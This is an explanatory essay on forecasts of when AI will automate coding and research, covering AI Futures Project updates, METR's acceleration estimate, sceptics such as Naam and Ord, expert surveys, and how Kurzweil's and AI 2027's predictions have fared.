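The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a threshold that is easier to recognise. It calls an AI system an "automated coder" if the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount, to mid-2030.

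To get a date from METR's chart, the forecasters had to guess what time horizon an automated coder would have, and in April they lowered the guess from three years to one. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches one year in July 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median, and three years in early 2029.

By August they had more doubts about this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1x means no effect, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If *U* is today's uplift, *T* the doubling time and 20x the uplift at which AI can replace the programmers,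 the wait is

T · log2( (20 − 1) / (U − 1) )

The table applies this formula to three starting values that they discuss, counting from August 2026.

| Basis for today's uplift | Uplift | Doubling time | Date for 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | 2x | 5 months | May 2028 |
| Anthropic's survey of its employees | 4x | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study | 1.04x | 5 months | April 2030 |

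The target is clearer than a time horizon, but today's value is harder to measure. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date to the other two, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it might have favoured values that fitted its existing views.

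### The November update

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project inferred that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4%.

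All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
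| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model that match a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |

These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the leading laboratories to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

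METR's report, which Lifland and his colleagues name as the biggest influence on their new forecast, concerns one company and contains evidence that outsiders can't see. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. At the low end of METR's range, progress sped up only 1.3x, and if AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be about 1.2x. That would not support the February 2027 date, which depends on 1.7x.

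Anthropic's employees also reported in informal polls that its latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. Under the August formula, an uplift of 12x would put the automated coder four months away. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

### Forecasts of later dates

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Under the survey's strict definition, AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median date was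 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records.

Forecasts of general AI depend heavily on how it is defined. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question requires more abilities, including assembling a model car, so the dates can differ by four years even if forecasters agree about the pace of AI.

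Toby Ord, who argues in his essays on scaling that each further gain requires far more computing, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. Such a slowdown would delay high thresholds much more than low ones. If the time horizon is 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it reaches a working year in about May 2028. If the doubling time rises to seven months at the end of 2026, it reaches a working year in about August 2029.

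Naam doubts that AI's help with AI research will compound. In September 2026, Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple model of such a loop, each gain in AI's ability leads to a further gain *r* times as large, and the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The loop sustains itself only if *r* is at least 1. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only 11 to 25% to the original gain. Naam's earlier essay gives the example of Intel, which for decades used its own chips to design better ones. The feedback helped maintain Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant.

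The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, argues the opposite. He says AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields AI can practise on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a famous open problem in about three years. Once AI is as good as the best researchers, he expects each copy to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, since it works about ten times as fast and never stops. That would speed up the labour of research but not the experiments, which still take computing. According to Noahpinion, the outcome depends on whether AI's skill at discovering new ideas grows faster than the difficulty of discovering them.

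METR's finding challenges Naam, who in September had seen no sign of acceleration. A twofold speed-up mostly caused by AI is far more than a 25% gain, although the two figures measure different things. But critics have questioned the cause. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), written by an OpenAI employee, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but this doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from other uses of computing, such as experiments.

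Not all the dates in the November update depend on the loop, however. Several of the methods extend recent trends and assume no further acceleration from automation, so Naam's evidence on how well AI does real research is a bigger problem for them. Of OpenAI's research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models completed only 86% without help, and Anthropic's chart of its own research showed no tasks that AI had completed entirely by itself. An AI researcher that can replace people has to do weeks of such work in a row. Extending a chart to 2027 assumes that this gap will close as benchmark scores rise.

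### How earlier forecasts have fared

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains dozens of predictions for 2009. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge, in random order, whether each had come true by 2011.

| Verdict | Share of 531 assessments |
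|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not be classified | 11% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were impressed that 42% of the predictions were rated true or weakly true, because many were specific. A second group of volunteers was harsher, judging 57% false or weakly false, but that test was neither blind nor randomised. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself, 102 of 108 predictions and 127 of 147 were judged correct. Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that readers should trust Kurzweil's model of continuing exponential trends in computing more than his judgement, since he doesn't seem to learn from his errors.

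The score is mostly evidence about how people would use cheaper computers and less about when machines would think. The same paper found that experts' predictions of AI timelines varied widely and looked no different from those of non-experts.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about the near future of AI, is easier to score because it names quantities and months. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two differ because the distribution is lopsided, with a peak in 2027 and a long tail of later years. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The scenario was clearly more than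 an illustration, though it would be unfair to treat it as a firm prediction.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Contrary to the scenario, China hadn't merged its AI projects, public interest in AI hadn't risen as expected on the chosen survey, and the leading laboratories' security was worse. The group graded its own work, and Naam disputes the result. By his reading, the scenario predicted that AI would complete 11-hour tasks with 80% success by July 2026, but the comparable figure for research inside OpenAI was then about 15 minutes.

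In August, the group estimated that AI's speed-up of research lagged well behind most of the scenario's other measures. By November, it calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of the change reflects the unreleased models that METR saw, so a forecast that looks late on public evidence can look early on private evidence.

The group's dates have moved back and forth. In January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Ten months later, they again forecast a superhuman researcher in 2027. It is sensible to revise a forecast when the evidence changes, but swings this large suggest each new date is much less certain than it sounds.

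Forecasters have also often underestimated the pace of progress. In 2021, the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual best was 50.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. METR's staff hadn't expected a large acceleration, according to thezvi, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

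These errors are a good reason to discount experts' benchmark forecasts that look slow, but a weaker reason to discount the panel's forecast of 2050. AI could beat every benchmark forecast and still take a long time to outperform good professionals in every occupation.

### If 2029 turns out to be right

Kurzweil's date has a clear test. In 2002, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test before the end of 2029. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a machine from people by conversation. The rules of the bet call for two-hour interviews, which are much longer than those in most such tests.

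Even if he wins, his reasoning will have been wrong in several places. In 2001 he estimated that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023, but $1,000 spent on an Nvidia H100 bought less than a hundredth of that. He thought the most promising route to the software was scanning the brain, whereas developers trained neural networks on text. Companies also made up for the hardware shortfall by spending far more, which his $1,000 curve doesn't show. Training Grok 4 cost $490 million, or 490,000 times the amount his curve assumes.

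Training compute for the largest language models is now about 10,000 times what it was in 2020. If budgets had stayed fixed while computing per dollar grew 40% a year, developers would not have reached today's level until around 2047. Human-level AI might then have come decades after 2029, although Kurzweil's price curve would have looked much the same.

Kurzweil's defenders reasonably reply that he expected progress in many technologies to combine, mentioned training large neural networks, and kept his 2029 prediction through years when most researchers thought it absurd. Cheaper chips also made the large training runs possible, so the general idea that abundant computing would lead to AI has held up well. If the 2029 date proves correct, it will be some evidence that he understood the overall pace better than his critics.

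If Kurzweil's 2029 date proves right, however, it will be only one of many dates that people named. Vinge's thirty years and Moravec's 2040 came from similar hardware trends, and with enough forecasts spread over the century, somebody was likely to be close. Armstrong and his co-authors praise the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, as often "right for the right reasons", because he identified actual obstacles, such as the difficulty computers had with ambiguous language. Kurzweil would deserve that praise much less, since his predictions for the intermediate steps failed.

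It would even reverse their advice to trust his model more than his judgement, because the hardware formula would have missed by a factor of about 100 while his judgement of the timing would have been sound. Anyone who then used the formula to defend 2045 would be relying on the part of his forecast that had failed.
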